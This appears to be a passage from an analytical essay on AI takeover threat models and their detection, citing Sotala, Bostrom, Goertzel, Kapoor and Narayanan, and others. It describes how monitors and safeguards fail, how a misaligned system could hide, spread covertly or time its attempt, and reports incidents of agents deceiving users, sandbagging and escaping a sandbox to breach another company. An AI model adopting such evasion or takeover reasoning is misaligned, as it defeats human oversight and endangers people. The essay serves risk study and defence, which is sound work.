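A company can measure how well its monitors detect rogue deployments by staging harmless imitations and counting how many the monitors catch. METR's exercise inside Anthropic, in which a researcher played a misaligned Claude, was an early version. If the monitors caught 27 of 30 staged cases, a lack of alerts at other times would be some evidence that no rogue deployment was under way. It would still be little evidence about kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to stage.

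METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides another check, from real cases. Of its 44 incidents, 25 involved both overstepping and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs. That is encouraging, but the list is biased because an agent that had done so would be much less likely to appear on it.

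An early case of covert distribution could already be on record as an ordinary break-in. A cybersecurity specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that the teams who defend companies' networks do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, because they only need to stop it. If companies kept their logs, investigators could search them again when they had better tools or knew what to look for, which is how Anthropic found its three break-ins.

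Investigators can also look for the resources a stage would use rather than the AI itself. They can check for secret training by comparing records of chip use with the jobs that staff approved. If every hour of use has a known purpose, large-scale secret training is very unlikely. The sandbagging experiments suggest that further training is the best way to check for a hidden ability. An older model's influence over its successor is harder to find because the developer approved the training run. A developer could train a small model without any text from the older model and compare it with the successor, though this would be expensive and might miss a subtle change.

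These methods work only if the system has already acted. A misaligned model that was only waiting, with no secret training, copies or helpers, would not yet have begun any of the stages. Bank accounts and network traffic would be normal, and the only evidence of its misalignment would be in its weights and its developers' training records.

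## Would a takeover have to follow this sequence?

Watching for hidden self-improvement, covert spread and the building of influence will reveal a takeover only if the takeover goes through those stages. Some critics doubt that any AI system could complete so many steps. Other writers, who take the danger seriously, think a system could skip most of these steps and still end up in control.

### Many steps and many attempts

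Suppose a system has to do five things to take over: hide its goal, become more capable unnoticed, copy itself to outside machines, gain money and helpers, and defeat the people who try to stop it. If each step has an independent 50% chance of success, the system has about a 3% chance of managing all five (0.5⁵ = 3.125%).

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) answers this kind of objection by arguing that there are many routes to a takeover and any one would be enough, so people would have to block them all. Repeated attempts raise the odds in the same way. If twenty independent attempts each have a 3.125% chance, at least one will succeed about 47% of the time.

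The same starting figure can therefore make a takeover look remote or almost as likely as not. Neither result is reliable, because real steps and attempts affect one another. The table shows how much the results change under different illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 50% each | 3% |
| Five steps that all depend on how capable the system is | 30% |
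| Twenty independent attempts at 3.125% each | 47% |
| Twenty attempts against the same defences, which have a 90% chance of stopping everything | 10% |
| Twenty attempts, with each failure halving the next one's chance | 6% |

In the second row, the system has an even chance of being extremely capable. Each step has a 90% chance of success if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but a system that is good enough to hide its goal is probably also good enough to do the rest. In the fourth row, each attempt has a 31% chance if the defences are weak and none if they are strong, so further attempts add very little once a few have failed. The last row assumes that defenders learn from each failure. Attackers can learn too, which would raise the figure again.

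Safeguards have the same problem. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the number of safeguards matters less than what they have in common. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attempts independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets past them all. But if all three rely on the same AI model to report misconduct, a dishonest model could defeat all three.

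Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, tried to quantify the steps. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a failure. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions to all hold. They estimated three from the published arguments of Bostrom and of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who disagrees with him.

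| Condition | Based on Bostrom | Based on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the system | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% |
| It does not develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% |
| All three | 51% | 10% |

Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions at 100% for convenience, though they thought one of them, that somebody builds a self-improving AI, was much less likely. If the chance of that were 10%, the estimate based on Bostrom would fall from 51% to 5%. They had little confidence in any of the figures and said some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The model is more useful for showing where two people disagree than for predicting a catastrophe.

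### Routes that skip a stage

A system might not need to improve itself. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that it would need only the abilities a takeover requires, and could be worse than people at everything else. He suggests hacking, biological warfare and social manipulation as candidates. Sotala also describes a "hardware overhang", in which computers are already powerful enough for advanced AI but nobody knows how to program it. One new algorithm could then let people run thousands or millions of AI systems on existing machines.

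Turchin and Denkenberger accept that an AI system might gain a decisive advantage from one very dangerous ability, but they expect that advantage to be much smaller than a superintelligence's. The system might have to win a physical war, for instance. They also think its owners could use it as a weapon, in which case people would be seizing power with the help of AI. A developer that watched only for escapes could miss either danger, because the system might never have escaped. Testing for particular abilities would be more likely to reveal the danger.

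Covert distribution may also be a poor strategy. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a system that collaborates with its owners has an advantage over one that runs away, because it doesn't have to spend resources on hiding and fighting. The runaway's former owners might also send a copy of it to hunt it down. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about 100 teams would reach human-level AI within two years of one another, or about a week apart on average, so a runaway might have very little time before it faced a rival.

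A system that collaborated with its owners could wait until it was superintelligent and in charge of large infrastructure before turning against them. Searching outside networks would reveal nothing, because the system would have no copies on them. The evidence, if any, would be on the developer's own machines and in the decisions to give the system more authority.

People might also let a system out deliberately. The reasons Sotala lists include competitive pressure, crime, a belief that the system deserves freedom, confidence that it is safe, and desperation, such as a dying owner's hope for a cure. A system could also be in control while still confined. In one of Sotala's examples, a system officially only advises a company, but its advice has always been right, so no employee will risk their job by going against it.

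Turchin and Denkenberger retell a story by the novelist Stanisław Lem that shows how an AI could do harm through advice alone. The AI recommends a brand of toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is safe by itself, but together they activate a dangerous pair of genes. The AI does this because people had asked it to stop population growth, not because it wants to hurt anyone.

An organisation that looked only for escapes would miss this kind of influence, since the advice arrives through the proper channels. It could also track how often staff reject the system's recommendations. If the rate falls from 10% to almost nothing, the system may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. Including some deliberately bad recommendations would help show which.

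Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation. For example, a government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work and generated most government revenue, that reason would weaken, and people could lose influence without any AI system planning it.

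The result could be similar to a takeover in the usual sense, even though there may be no system that wants control. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing work to AI is not a permanent loss of control if people still have a realistic way to take it back. An organisation can test whether they do. A hospital that can run for a week without its AI system still has a choice about using it, but one that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work may not.

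Most of the evidence for gradual disempowerment would be public, such as employment figures, tax revenue and the share of decisions that people still make. But a prosperous society that was happy with its machines could produce the same figures, so they would not show whether people could still change course.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Scenarios that end in open conflict depend on a superintelligence being able to defeat humanity. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, lists this assumption among several serious flaws in Bostrom's book. He objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and doubts that a very intelligent system could easily outwit eight billion people who did not want to be enslaved or killed. He also argues that making a machine faster only saves time, because a machine ten times slower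 could do the same things if people waited ten times as long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time is what would make such a system dangerous. At a million times human speed, a group of AI scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI adds that a system would not have to be all-powerful, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there is much they cannot do.

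The reply works well for problems that thinking can solve, but less well for anything that requires waiting for the physical world. MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough needed a huge particle accelerator, building it could matter more than speed of thought. The factor of a million is also an estimate of what physics allows, and no existing AI system comes close to it. So Davis's doubts about a sudden, open victory are reasonable, but they barely apply to a system that people gradually put in charge.

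Davis also thought that teaching a machine ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI. He suggested telling it not to do anything that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI answered that a system could understand human morality without following it. Events have supported both of them. Language models understand ordinary ethics fairly well, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that their actions were unethical and carried on.

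Davis's simplest safeguard was an off switch inside the machine, where the system could neither find nor block it. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this can work for a system on known hardware, but argue that it is less effective when several organisations run parts of a process, or when essential services would fail if the system were switched off. Davis also had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

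### Possible, but how likely?

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) accepts that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's case has some logical foundation, but says they often present arguments that a terrible outcome is possible as if they had shown it to be likely. For example, showing that a system could hide its goals until it was strong enough to win doesn't show how many systems would. Goertzel makes this criticism even though he expected human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, sooner than most experts did.

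He also argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the dangers of one design, a system that maximises a reward, as dangers of AI in general. That distinction is less reassuring now than in 2015, because companies train their leading models partly by rewarding them for high scores. The experiments on reward-seeking suggest that this training can shape what a model aims for, though not always, and they don't show that it makes a model aim for power.

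The usual reply is that a possibility can deserve attention without being likely. Baum and colleagues point out that even the 10% they derived from Goertzel's arguments would be extremely high for a global catastrophe, and could justify extensive regulation. This is a good reason to study the danger and take precautions, but it doesn't show that a takeover will probably happen. The 10% also depends on assigning a probability of 100% to three of the six conditions. Goertzel's criticism still applies to anyone who concludes, without further evidence, that a takeover will happen because it could.

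### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while remaining tools. They reject the picture of AI as a new species that might rival humanity, and argue that people can keep control of it. They also argue that companies will not trust a system with important work until it has done well at less important work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

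Much of their case rests on how slowly organisations change. Before a new AI ability affects the economy, somebody has to build a product, companies have to reorganise their work around it, and regulators may have to approve it. Each delay gives people time to notice problems. This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover through trusted institutions, because an AI system cannot run a ministry until the ministry adopts it.

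Slow adoption is a weaker objection to a takeover by an AI system that breaks into computers, because such a system does not have to wait for its victims to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar concession about human misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They write that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. They want governments to strengthen defences across society, because keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier that rivals can get past within months. Better defences would also help against an escaped system, whatever its motives.

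In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. Thompson objects that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, which could justify keeping some products off the market. They reply that such restrictions have significant drawbacks and need a stronger justification when the harms have not yet occurred. The objection still matters for their argument about trust, because a company can learn from a system's record on easy work only if the system behaves the same way when it has more ability and authority.

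Slow change might not prevent a takeover. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one group could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump in AI ability. Sienicki and Sienicki note that smooth progress can still be too fast for people to control. For instance, if developers improve their systems every four months and regulators need a year to respond, each response may arrive three versions late. This delay is not always dangerous, since an existing rule may already cover the new versions.

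The two camps agree more about the near future than their titles suggest. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, agree that before very powerful general AI arrives, systems like today's are mostly ordinary tools. They expected AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, even as it mastered the benchmarks. So far, agents that can do weeks of programming but struggle to run a shop fit that expectation. The camps mainly disagree about what happens later, which current failures can't settle.

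### From a disaster to a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki's paper, published in October 2026, examines what would have to go wrong for AI to eliminate humanity or permanently end human control. They mainly argue that each step needs its own evidence. An experiment in which a model copies itself is weak evidence that it could defeat a government. A disaster that kills millions would not by itself end humanity, because people live in many places and often recover from terrible losses. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

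They express this with a simple equation:

chance of permanent loss = chance of catastrophe × chance that people do not recover + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

The paper gives no probabilities, but an example shows how the equation works. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI, and a 95% chance of recovering from it. The chance of permanent loss through a catastrophe is then 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total chance of permanent loss is 1.5%, and two thirds of that comes from the gradual loss of control.

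This answers some of the most alarming scenarios, in which a successful cyberattack or pandemic seems to lead straight to extinction. It answers the possibility of takeover less completely, because an AI system could control humanity's future while most people were still alive and even prosperous. The paper includes that outcome in its definition of permanent loss. It also rejects the idea that owning the machines and writing the laws guarantees that humans will stay in control, since a person may approve a decision without being able to judge it.

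Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as institutions learned from accidents, which is some reason for optimism. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen with AI, but point out that institutions can improve and still fall behind. The early accidents would also have to be small enough to learn from.

### Would early failures warn people in time?

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a misaligned system gives no warning before it acts against people. Goertzel thinks it would probably give itself away first. To deceive people, it would have to know which behaviour they object to and keep its story consistent, and in his words, "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". Baum and colleagues named this alternative the "sordid stumble". In 2017 they gave it 90% of the weight in their model, since the AI systems of the time were far from able to outwit people.

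The incidents of 2026 look more like stumbles. Agents cheated, deceived people and broke into other companies' systems long before any could have taken over the world, and people found out. This is evidence for Goertzel's view, but it comes only from systems that were caught, so it cannot rule out that others are hiding their goals more successfully. Models can already underperform on purpose in tests, which suggests that some ability to deceive develops well before the ability to take over.

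An AI's mistake also helps defenders only if someone is looking for it. Baum and colleagues note that even a poor liar can succeed if people make little effort to catch it. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) relays a finding that monitors reading the agents' written reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but those monitors were not running during the tests.

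The public may not hear about a failure either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's new law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The attack became public anyway, partly because the victim was another company. If a similar failure stayed inside one developer's network, others might learn nothing from it.

Once the summer's incidents were public, many people treated them as a warning. Joshua Saxe, a security expert who considered OpenAI's testing "totally normal", told Scientific American that people would look back on the attack as a turning point in AI safety. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and obscures other important issues, but it also reports that recent events led worried researchers to call for a slowdown.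 Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) notes that warnings about human extinction were increasingly reaching the public, and presents its own view of the incidents as a middle ground between those of security experts and AI safety researchers.

Developers can take a warning seriously and still respond in the wrong way. Suppose they find 100 misaligned systems over several years because each does something obviously wrong, and they train that behaviour away. If the training gives 90 systems better goals and teaches the other 10 to hide their goals, all 100 will look safe. The developers will have removed most of the danger, but also the signs they used to detect it. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning had a similar effect on a small scale.

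Competition between AI systems could make early attempts more likely. For example, a system might have a 5% chance of taking over now and a 30% chance in a year if no rival acts first. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will act first and shut it out, waiting gives the system only a 3% chance, so it does better by acting at once. Sotala calls one version of this "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which several systems act despite poor odds because they expect their odds to get worse.

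Such attempts would be noticed, but they could still do terrible harm. Sotala says a system has a "major strategic advantage" if it cannot take over the world but could cause a global catastrophe, which he defines as one that kills at least ten million people. A disaster on that scale might persuade governments to act together. It could also leave them too weakened or divided to do so, in which case the next system to try would face less resistance.
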